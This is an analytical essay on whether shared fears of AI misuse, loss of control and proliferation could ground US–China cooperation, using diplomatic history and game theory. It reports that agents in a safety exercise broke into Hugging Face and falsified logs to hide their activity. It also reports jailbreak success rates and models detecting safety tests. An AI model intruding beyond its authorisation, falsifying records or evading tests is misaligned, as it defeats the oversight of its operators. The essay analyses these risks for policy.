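# Can shared fears of AI misuse and loss of control ground cooperation between the United States and China?

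## What are the common threats, and what have Washington and Beijing agreed so far?

The United States and China lead the world in developing artificial intelligence (AI), and each government treats the other as its main competitor. Both also face dangers from AI that would cross borders. Some scholars and officials argue that these common threats, which would harm both countries and which neither can remove alone, give the two governments a reason to manage advanced AI jointly despite their rivalry. They usually cite three: misuse by terrorists or criminals, loss of control over AI systems, and the spread of dangerous capabilities to other states or groups.

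Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause serious harm. Specialists worry mostly about non-state actors, such as terrorist networks or criminal gangs. In the early 1990s, members of one such group, the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, tried and failed to make weapons from anthrax and botulinum toxin. They had more success with sarin, a nerve agent, and killed more than a dozen people with it on the Tokyo subway in 1995. An AI model able to find the mistakes in their biological work would have given them what specialists call uplift, the extra ability to cause harm that a person gains from an AI system.

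Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. This can happen without a malicious user. The main worry is agents, programs that use an AI model to carry out long tasks by themselves, for instance by visiting websites and running code. In July 2026, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents running on models from the American company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They then tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. It would be more serious if agents did the same to a power grid or a hospital and the people running the agents could not shut them down.

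Dangerous capabilities can spread, a problem known as AI proliferation, because trained models are easy to copy. Only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time), but the finished model is a file of numbers, called parameters or "weights". Some developers publish this file on purpose, creating an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and alter. Others lose control of it. In early 2023 the American company Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers. Within about a week somebody had posted them on a public forum, and Meta could not recall the copies. LLaMA was not dangerous by present standards, but a later model with expert knowledge of pathogens or of breaking into computers would be just as easy to copy.

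US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has led the American side in the recent AI talks with China. He has suggested that the two governments could discuss autonomous agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

### From Bletchley to Beijing, 2023–2026

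Much of the US-Chinese discussion of these dangers takes place in Track II dialogues, in which experts talk without formally representing their governments. These dialogues can develop ideas but do not bind either government. The two governments have a shorter record of official talks.

The diplomatic record effectively begins in November 2023, when the British government hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. The declaration mentioned both intentional misuse and unintended problems of control, and it singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology as fields of particular concern. It created no obligations and no separate arrangement between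 Washington and Beijing.

Later that month President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met in California and agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI. Officials from the White House and the State Department met a delegation led by the Chinese Foreign Ministry in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Each side explained how it saw the risks of AI and what it was doing about them. They issued no joint statement. In separate accounts, the Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. The Biden administration held no second round of talks, although Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that November that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

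Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and met Xi in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October. The published result was a trade deal. Its terms, listed in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), include Chinese commitments on fentanyl ingredients, export controls for rare earth elements, and retaliation against American semiconductor manufacturers. In Beijing's readout, Xi mentioned AI only as one of several fields suited to cooperation, along with money laundering and infectious disease.

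Expectations were higher for Trump's state visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. AI safety was among the issues that had "loomed large" beforehand, according to *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum of specialists in US–China technology relations. The leaders agreed on a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", a general formula that the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists first among the results. They also agreed to create a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. The Board of Trade seems to be meant for "non-sensitive goods", a phrase that the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* interpreted as excluding AI and advanced semiconductors.

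It is less clear what the Beijing summit decided about AI itself. Ten days later, Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai published a comment crediting the summit with moving AI into "a more pragmatic framework for bilateral strategic dialogue". Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, lists better communication on AI risks among the results of the year's summits, but does not separate what the leaders agreed in May from what they agreed in September.

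### The September 2026 agreement

The two governments reached the September agreement in two steps, first in New York and then in Washington. On Sunday 20 September, Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang in Manhattan. Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent presented the idea as a line of communication, not as anything like a treaty, and that Greer said export controls on AI chips were not up for discussion. Li called the talks "not bad". Beijing did not answer the proposal at the time, and the official readout in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has a single sentence on AI, stating that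 the two teams discussed it.

Four days later, a Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesman described the New York session as the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials who negotiate tariffs had AI on their agenda in New York, whereas diplomats and security officials had conducted the Geneva talks.

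Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September. The White House published its account of the results late on 25 September in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the passage on AI. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own account on 26 September, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), which lists AI seventh.

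| | White House | Chinese Foreign Ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreement to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreement to establish one for "AI incidents" |
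| Definition of an incident | None | None |
| Start date for the channel | None | None |

Apart from the name, the two versions are nearly the same. Both refer to a "next" exchange, which suggests that the governments counted the New York talks as an earlier one, though Yeni Şafak describes the November round as the inaugural one. The timing differs slightly, because the American wording is "by" November rather than "in" November, which allows an earlier date.

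On 22 September Trump announced that his administration would call AI "super intelligence", or SI, in official communications. The White House then listed the use of the new term among the points the two leaders had agreed on, and Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" it. Beijing kept to "AI" in its own list. Asked about the discrepancy, China's Foreign Ministry said it respected the American wording but neither confirmed nor denied Trump's account of the conversation, as The Straits Times' *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI* reports. American and Chinese texts therefore use different terms, SI and AI respectively, when they describe the same talks.

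The incident channel was the more concrete half of the agreement, but the governments left most of its details undecided. An incident channel is an agreed line that one government uses to warn the other of a serious AI incident; some commentators compared this one to the Cold War "red telephone". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to use it for, or what one side would have to tell the other. The Greek trade publication InfoCom made the same point in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) and added that the White House had given no start date for the channel. The Chinese list also includes a planned memorandum between the two armed forces on crisis communication, but as a separate item that doesn't mention AI.

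Officials on the two sides soon described the purpose of the dialogue differently. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). On 28 September, the Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" towards AI that benefits everyone, and added that the United Nations should have the central role in governing the technology, according to Yeni Şafak.

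### Shenzhen and after

In the second week of November, Bessent spoke about the agreement to the National Committee on US–China Relations, a private American organisation that runs Track II dialogues with China. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports him saying that the dialogue should protect both countries from the risks of AI and prevent misunderstandings. He expected the two governments to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release, and described the incident channel as still being set up.

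Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. It was their third meeting of the year and, Ng reported, lasted about an hour. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (News, *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions*, 2026). The state news agency Xinhua gave a broader account, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

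Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and of "moderate regulations for safety purposes" on which he and Xi would work together, according to *Bessent*, an Epoch Times report by Frudd (2026). On the day of the meeting, though, the Euronews headline *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) had put the two leaders on opposite sides over worldwide rules. The two reports are compatible if Trump had only a bilateral arrangement in mind. Nine days after the meeting, neither government had explained how the military understanding would work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

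It is unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place separately from the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. In September, the Korea Times said the promise probably referred to that meeting, while VOA expected a round of talks "around or during" the APEC summit. The reports on Shenzhen by A News, Rediff and Frudd mention no separate session of the dialogue, and none quotes an official describing the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange. Three short news reports are not enough evidence to conclude that officials did not meet.

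As of early December, the two presidents were next expected to meet at the Group of 20 (G20) summit, which the United States had scheduled for 14 and 15 December at Trump's resort in Miami. CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* reported that both confirmed the meeting in September. NCUSCR's *Summarizing Shenzhen* (2026), the National Committee's page for an interview about the APEC summit in Shenzhen, still listed the meeting as expected after that summit. Stan reported in September that the American government had asked the G20 not to govern AI.

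## Why would a shared fear lead rivals to cooperate?

Washington and Beijing agree in general terms on what could go wrong with AI, but that does not commit either of them to act. Each may leave the work to the other, or decide that precautions would set it back too far in the competition. Scholars of international relations have long argued about when states overcome this problem. The most pessimistic, the realists, argue that each state must rely on itself because no world government protects states from one another. Even realists accept that states may cooperate against a common threat. Stein (1990), in *Why Nations Cooperate*, summarises their view: states cooperate only in that case, and such cooperation is temporary or of little consequence.

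The argument for managing AI jointly builds on this exception. It does not require the two governments to like each other or to share values, but it does require five premises:

1. The harm would reach both countries. This may be true of some threats and not others, so it needs separate answers for terrorists and criminals who use AI, for systems that escape control, and for dangerous AI in the hands of third parties.
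2. Neither country can prevent the harm alone. Here too the answer may differ between the three threats.
3. Joint action would lower the danger. The usual evidence is American and Soviet cooperation against the spread of nuclear weapons, which helps only if that experience carries over to AI.
4. For each government, the gain would exceed the cost, including any advantage handed to the rival. This depends on what the two could do together without strengthening a rival, on whether American chip export controls stand in the way, and on whether reciprocal restraint or a formal agreement is the better route.
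5. Both governments believe all of this. The tests are how highly Washington and Beijing rank the risks, and whether either can tell a safety proposal from a bid for advantage.

The argument fails if any one of these is false. A danger might threaten both countries, but if each can handle it at home, they have nothing to negotiate. Or cooperation might be in both countries' interest, but one of them doubts that it is.

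Rivals have reasoned this way before. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) lists risks that no single actor can manage first among the reasons rivals cooperate on strategic technology, and gives the example of Sino-American agreements against money laundering through cryptocurrency. The paper also explains that a country that leads in AI may refuse to cooperate because it fears that joint safety research will expose sensitive information or help its rival catch up.

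### Common interests and common aversions

In *Coordination and collaboration* (1982), which he later reprinted in *Why Nations Cooperate*, the political scientist Arthur Stein gave an influential explanation of why self-interested states sometimes give up making decisions independently. He distinguished two kinds of problem that need different kinds of agreement.

In a dilemma of common aversions, both sides want to avoid the same outcome, but there is more than one way to avoid it and they may disagree about which is best. Stein's example is two cars arriving at a crossing at the same time. Both drivers want to avoid a collision, but each would rather go first. Any clear rule about who goes first solves the problem. Stein calls this coordination, and it needs no inspectors because neither driver has a reason to break the rule when doing so would cause a crash.

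In a dilemma of common interests, both sides prefer an outcome that they cannot reach by acting separately. The best-known case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. Stein classifies arms control as a dilemma of common interests because each state would like the other to disarm while it secretly keeps its own weapons. Cooperation in these cases, which Stein calls collaboration, is much harder to arrange, and the agreement has to define cheating and give each side a way to detect it.

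A common aversion would help rivals cooperate, but Stein's discussion of shared pasture suggests that a shared fear of AI may not be one. Herders who graze their animals on common land all dislike seeing the grass destroyed, but each would find it worse to hold back while the others kept grazing. The ruined pasture is therefore only each herder's second-worst result. A government could see AI safety in the same way. If it restrains its own companies and its rival does not, it bears the burden of precautions, remains exposed to the danger and falls behind. It may prefer that neither side takes precautions to being the only one that does.

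On some of the issues the two governments are discussing, reaching agreement may matter more to each than getting its preferred terms. For example, each may prefer its own definition of an incident for the new channel, but both would probably accept the other's rather than have a warning misunderstood.

The assurance game falls between these two situations. Both sides want the same outcome most, but each will do its part only if it expects the other to do so. Stein's example is the extradition of criminals. Some states hand over fugitives on an informal understanding that their counterparts will reciprocate, while others insist on a treaty, which in Stein's view supplies only assurance.

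In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, James Fearon argues that almost every problem of international cooperation contains both of Stein's dilemmas, one after the other. States first bargain over which of many possible agreements to adopt, then have to enforce the one they chose. Two governments that both want an AI agreement could therefore fail at the bargaining stage, before either has a chance to cheat.

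### Whose safeguards count?

Protection from a common threat is what economists call a public good, meaning that a country can benefit from it without contributing. This creates a temptation to free ride, or let others provide the protection. The strength of that temptation depends on how the separate contributions combine.

Economists had traditionally assumed that contributions to a public good add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other possibilities. Under the best-shot rule, everyone gets the level set by the largest single contribution. If one country invents a vaccine and publishes the recipe, a second country gains nothing by inventing it again. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone gets the level set by the smallest contribution. Hirshleifer (1985) wrote this as X = min(xᵢ), where xᵢ is what member i contributes and X is what every member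 receives. A sea wall around an island works this way, because the water comes in at the lowest stretch.

Free riding should be rarest under the weakest-link rule, since a member who contributes less than the others lowers its own protection too. It should be most common under the best-shot rule. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested both predictions in experiments where participants chose their contributions in sequence, and the results strongly confirmed them. But the participants were not governments, and they were not competing to lead the world in a technology.

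In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays by American and Chinese participants in a Track II dialogue, Kyle Chan warns of safety arbitrage, in which a malicious user looks for the least guarded AI system, whichever country made it. If American companies train their models to refuse requests for help with a pathogen and Chinese companies do not, a terrorist can use a Chinese model. The reverse is also true. Extra safeguards in one country therefore achieve little until the other country catches up.

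One country can reduce other dangers on its own. If it finds and repairs a flaw in widely used open-source software, it protects everybody who installs the repair, which makes such repairs a best-shot good. *America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) recommends that the American government pay for them on a large scale, which it could do without Beijing's agreement.

### A worked example

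Suppose two states each decide whether to guard their AI models. The numbers in this example are invented. Each state would lose 100 in a catastrophe. The chance of a catastrophe is 2% if both states guard and 10% otherwise, so this is a weakest-link problem. A state that guards loses 3. If only one state guards, it also loses r, and the other gains a competitive advantage worth r.

If both states guard, each expects to lose 2 from catastrophe (2% of 100) and gives up 3 to guard, for a total of −5. If neither guards, each expects to lose 10. If only one guards, both expect to lose 10 from catastrophe, but the one that guards also gives up 3 and falls behind by r, while its rival gains r. The table gives State A's result first in each pair.

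| | State B guards | State B does not guard |
|---|---|---|
| State A guards | −5, −5 | −13 − r, −10 + r |
| State A does not guard | −10 + r, −13 − r | −10, −10 |

Suppose that both states are guarding and one considers stopping. Its payoff would change from −5 to −10 + r, which is worse if r is below 5, so mutual guarding is stable below that limit. The limit equals the reduction in risk multiplied by the loss (8% of 100), minus the cost of guarding (3).

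Even when r is below 5, both states can remain unguarded although each would prefer that both guarded. If State A expects State B not to guard, A is better off not guarding either, because −10 is better than −13 − r. This is the assurance game, in which each state's choice depends on how likely it thinks the other is to guard. Guarding is the better choice only if a state puts that chance above (3 + r) ÷ 8, which is 50% when r is 1 and 87.5% when r is 4. Each side therefore needs more assurance as the competitive stakes rise, even though both still want the same result.

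When r is above 5, a state does better by not guarding, even if it is certain its rival will guard. Neither guards, so both end up at −10, although both would prefer the −5 they would get if both guarded. The assurance game has become a prisoner's dilemma, which promises will not solve. The two states would need a way to detect and punish violations, or to reduce r.

These results depend heavily on the weakest-link assumption. Suppose instead that contributions add up, so that the risk falls from 10% if neither state guards to 6% if one does and 2% if both do. Mutual guarding still gives each state −5. But a state that stopped guarding would now add only 4 to its expected loss while saving 3, so mutual guarding would be stable only if r were below 1. Safety arbitrage makes it harder for a country to protect itself alone, but it gives both countries a stronger reason to keep an agreement.

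Beliefs matter as much as the real risks. In the original example, a government that expects mutual guarding to reduce the risk by only four points, from 10% to 6%, sees a benefit of 4 and still a cost of 3, so it will cooperate only if r is below 1. Suppose r is 2 and the other government expects the full eight-point reduction. The convinced government would guard if it could count on its rival, but it knows the doubtful one will not guard in any case, so neither does. A government that expected a reduction of less than three points would not want mutual guarding even if r were zero.

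### Does it matter who gains more?

So far each state has considered only its own results, and r has stood for whatever a lead is worth to it. Many realists think states also care about what a rival gets from a deal, since the rival may one day use those gains against them. This is a concern with relative gains, as opposed to the absolute gains each side makes for itself.

Joseph Grieco made this objection in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), a critique of a group of theorists that included Stein. Stein had explicitly assumed that states try to maximise their own returns. Grieco found it hard to see how theorists who assumed this could also claim to start from the realist picture of the world.

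Two replies tried to establish when relative gains matter. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, agreed that they obstruct cooperation between two states. But he found that they matter much less if the underlying problem is not already a prisoner's dilemma, and less still if there are more than two competitors. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, used a simple game-theoretic model to link a state's concern about relative gains to the constraints it faces rather than to fixed preferences.

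In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993), Grieco replied that Snidal's assumptions had let him avoid the realist case, and that Powell's model, although useful, left out other reasons for states to worry about relative gains. Snidal answered with a further proof that the problem shrinks as the number of states grows.

That proof is of limited reassurance here, because the competition for the lead in AI is largely between two countries. Snidal's point about the underlying problem is more useful, as the worked example shows. Suppose a government counts every point its rival loses as a quarter of a point gained for itself. It will then keep to mutual guarding only if r is below 2.4, instead of 5. If r is 1, the agreement survives until the government values its rival's losses at about 44% of its own gains. If r is 4, anything above about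 8% breaks it. Valuing a rival's losses therefore does most damage to agreements that were already close to the limit. Powell's work suggests also asking whether a lead of a few months in AI could be turned into lasting military or economic power. A government that thinks so has reason to treat even a small advantage as dangerous.

### A narrow version and a broad one

Arguments for the two countries to cooperate on AI differ in scope. In the narrow version, Washington and Beijing work together to keep dangerous capabilities away from non-state actors and go on competing in everything else. In the broad version, they also limit each other's development of AI.

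Zheng Lefeng, a Chinese contributor to the Brookings collection, gives the main reason for preferring the narrow version. He argues that the two governments see the threat from non-state actors in much the same way, and that dealing with it is mostly technical risk management, with little bearing on ideology or the balance of power. The aim would be to restrict such actors' access to the most dangerous capabilities without holding back either country's AI. In the terms of the worked example, Zheng expects r to be small. Neither government gains much advantage over the other from a model that will help a stranger make a toxin.

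The practical proposals are also modest. Chan suggests common guidelines on which cyber, chemical and biological requests models should refuse, an exchange of information about people who have tried to misuse them, and emergency lines of communication. Emergency lines could help if a group attacked one country and made the attack appear to come from the other. Qi Haotian, another Chinese contributor, adds that cooperation should concentrate on specific high-risk uses, proceed in small steps and leave room for economic development. Leaving that room limits the narrow version, since it would rule out safeguards that heavily burden legitimate users.

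Michael O'Hanlon, an American contributor, supports Chan's proposals but doubts that they will be enough, because biological laboratories and computers are much harder to monitor than nuclear facilities, which are large and distinctive. He also thinks such measures will probably work only if the major powers act with a shared purpose instead of using advanced technology against one another, and he even calls for a settlement between China and Taiwan. If he is right, the two governments cannot separate this problem from their rivalry as easily as Zheng hopes. Zheng accepts that an agreement between two countries would leave gaps, because malicious users could turn to the least regulated system elsewhere, and he wants it to lead to a multilateral arrangement.

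The best argument for the broad version is that the narrow one leaves out some of the worst dangers. Keeping terrorists away from a model does not stop the model from escaping the control of the company that built it. The narrow version may not keep terrorists away for long either. Brundage and Werner point out that as the two countries advance the technology, others can more easily reproduce what they have built. Safeguards on today's best models will not prevent somebody else from later building an equally capable model without safeguards. On this view, the danger begins in the two countries' own most advanced development, so they have to deal with it there.

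Brundage and Werner do not go that far. They want the United States to keep competing for the lead while agreeing with China on guardrails that stop either side's systems from causing a catastrophe. They suggest that each country could check that the other was keeping its commitments by tracking the use of computing power. They argue that both countries want humanity to survive, but that their interests conflict over relative gains and the distribution of power. The shared interest in survival makes the broad version appealing, but limits on development would also affect the balance of power. A government that secretly kept building while its rival held back might win a decisive lead, so r could be very large. Coordinated slowing might reduce the danger more than any narrow agreement and still leave the two governments in a prisoner's dilemma.

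### Could each country simply defend itself?

The opposing view is that neither government needs the other's help. It follows from the realist principle of self-help, which Stein describes as the belief that a state can secure its survival only through its own efforts and must not depend on others. On this view, each government should regulate its own AI companies, protect its own networks and prepare its own hospitals for an outbreak. It would then not need to trust a competitor or reveal anything to it.

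This is right whenever a country's defences work regardless of what the other country does. Suppose, in the worked example, that guarding cut a state's own risk from 10% to 2% even if its rival did nothing. Each state would then guard for its own sake as long as r was below 5, and neither would need an agreement. Stein sees no conflict in situations like this, where independent choices already give both sides what they most want. Self-help also works for best-shot goods such as software repairs, if one country is willing to pay.

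Neither country can fully protect itself alone when the danger comes from weak safeguards in the other. American rules cannot stop a criminal from using a poorly secured Chinese model, and Chinese rules cannot contain an agent that has escaped from an American laboratory. A government can reduce the damage from such failures abroad, but it can do little to make them less likely.

Most real cases lie in between, and there good defences at home can weaken the reason to cooperate. If each state could cut the damage from a catastrophe from 100 to 50, mutual guarding would save it an expected 4 instead of 8, still at a cost of 3. The agreement would then be stable only if r were below 1, although without the agreement each state would still face a 10% chance of catastrophe.

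## Do both countries face the same danger from terrorists and criminals using AI?

The United States and China share some dangers of AI misuse more than others. An epidemic is the harm terrorists might cause with AI that either country would find hardest to keep out. A contagious disease released in one would probably reach the other, whichever the attackers meant to hurt. A toxin harms only the people exposed to it, and a hacked company is mostly one country's loss. How serious these dangers are depends partly on how much AI helps people carry out such attacks.

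### What AI might add to a biological weapon

A novice could ask an AI model to explain technical papers, suggest a plan and help work out why an experiment failed, but it is uncertain how much this would help. The Diplomat's *The 2024 China-US AI Dialogue Should Start With an Eye on Chem-Bio* (2024) cited analyses, including some by the RAND Corporation, which found that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, gave unskilled people little more help than the internet did. The main obstacle was a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill people acquire over years of laboratory work and cannot easily get from a text. An attacker must also obtain materials and spread the agent. Chan, in the Brookings collection, calls spreading it a key bottleneck, though he thinks AI could help with that too.

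Trained scientists already have the practical skill, so AI could help them in other ways, such as through biological design tools, which are specialised programs that propose new proteins or other biological molecules. The Diplomat's article argued that these tools increase the maximum harm a skilled person could do. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI developers, said that AI agents may increasingly run several such tools across a whole research project. It warned that this could make biological capabilities more accessible and more sophisticated. Fattahi's (2026) summary of the expert report *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that 23% of high-performing biological AI tools have potential for misuse. These tools are still of little use to most terrorists if, as most researchers believed in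 2024, users need a solid grounding in biology.

The best evidence on novices comes from a randomised trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 153 people with very little laboratory experience had eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They worked alone on tasks that together resembled producing a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally filter out dangerous requests.

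Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the difference could easily be chance. AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, against 55.3% of those without AI, a gap that narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Yet both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching somebody work teaches manual technique better than reading instructions.

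The trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, but so few people did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers later pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would be a hindrance, to 2.62. The participants' job was easier than a terrorist's in some ways, because they had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the steps into one project. It was harder in that they could study only during the sessions.

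The results also apply only to novices and to models that developers have since replaced several times. Trained researchers can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, so they may gain more from the same model.

In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all released new models with extra protections to stop them from helping with weapons, according to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. The companies had not shown that their models would enable an attack, but they could not rule it out. More recently, some developers have slowed the public release of agents that use biological tools, as NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reports.

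### Safeguards in Chinese and American models

These precautions do little against safety arbitrage, in which an attacker looks for the least guarded model. If the attacker finds one that complies and is good enough for the task, the other models' refusals have only slowed the attacker down. The danger to both countries therefore depends on the ability of the best model that will comply.

That model may be only months behind the leaders. In June 2026 the Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested it and found it about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. If only the leading developers guard their models, an unguarded model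 may be able to do the same things within a year. The delay could be different for biological weapons, because CAISI compared the models on software, science and mathematics and did not test whether they could help someone make a pathogen.

In 2025 CAISI also compared the safeguards of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with those of four American models, three from OpenAI and one, Opus 4, from Anthropic, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. When the testers used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's model answered 94% of malicious requests and the American models answered 8%, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*.

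The results for GLM-5.2 were more mixed. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests for help with hacking, even when the testers used a jailbreak. But it refused none of ten tasks that required developing an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models in the test, but much more often than the American ones. CAISI measured whether each model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean the model gave useful help.

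The test conditions also favoured the American models. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai might apply on its website, but tested the American models with their developers' filters on. This comparison is fair for attackers who can download and run a large model themselves, but it may exaggerate the gap for those who would use an ordinary chatbot.

CAISI's political position is another reason to look for confirmation elsewhere. When NIST, its parent agency, announced the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented them as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict Chinese AI* used CAISI's reports to argue that the United States should set back China's AI developers.

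However, Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, found a similar difference when it monitored models from 15 developers around the world in the third quarter of 2025. Only Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT models consistently scored above 80 in its safeguard tests, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter reported that safeguards against misuse were improving by May 2026. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), Shanghai AI Laboratory, which runs its own tests of frontier models, calls AI safety a global public good and urges collective action.

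Safeguards also vary a great deal within each country. Researchers at FAR.AI, an organisation that tests AI security, found that attackers with little skill could bypass DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards in 98–100% of attempts (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*). A three-year-old jailbreak also worked on that model, but not on two other Chinese models, Qwen3.6-Max and Kimi K2.6, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. FAR.AI then tested four American models. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood its attacks, but it broke the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each (FAR.AI, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*).

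The companies' wider safety practices show much the same pattern. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the best overall grade, a C+. It gave China's Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D- each, and failed DeepSeek, the American company xAI and the French company Mistral. Chinese officials therefore have reason to worry about xAI's Grok, as American officials do about DeepSeek. Common rules for the two countries would not cover Mistral.

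Rules on what models should refuse would be less effective for open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), who include Z.ai staff, acknowledge this in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They expect the risk to be concentrated among well-resourced attackers, because altering and running the largest models takes a great deal of computing power and expertise. These attackers are also the most likely to have the laboratory skills that Hong's novices lacked. But anyone who alters a model can pass the copy on to people who could not have altered it themselves.

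### Criminal hackers and suspected state backing

Criminals can use AI for hacking and fraud against companies and individuals in either country. One low-skilled attacker used Claude and OpenAI's coding agent Codex to break into 14 companies, according to a headline listed by the newsletter Last Week in AI. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) notes that fraudsters increasingly use deepfakes, which are AI-generated imitations of real people.

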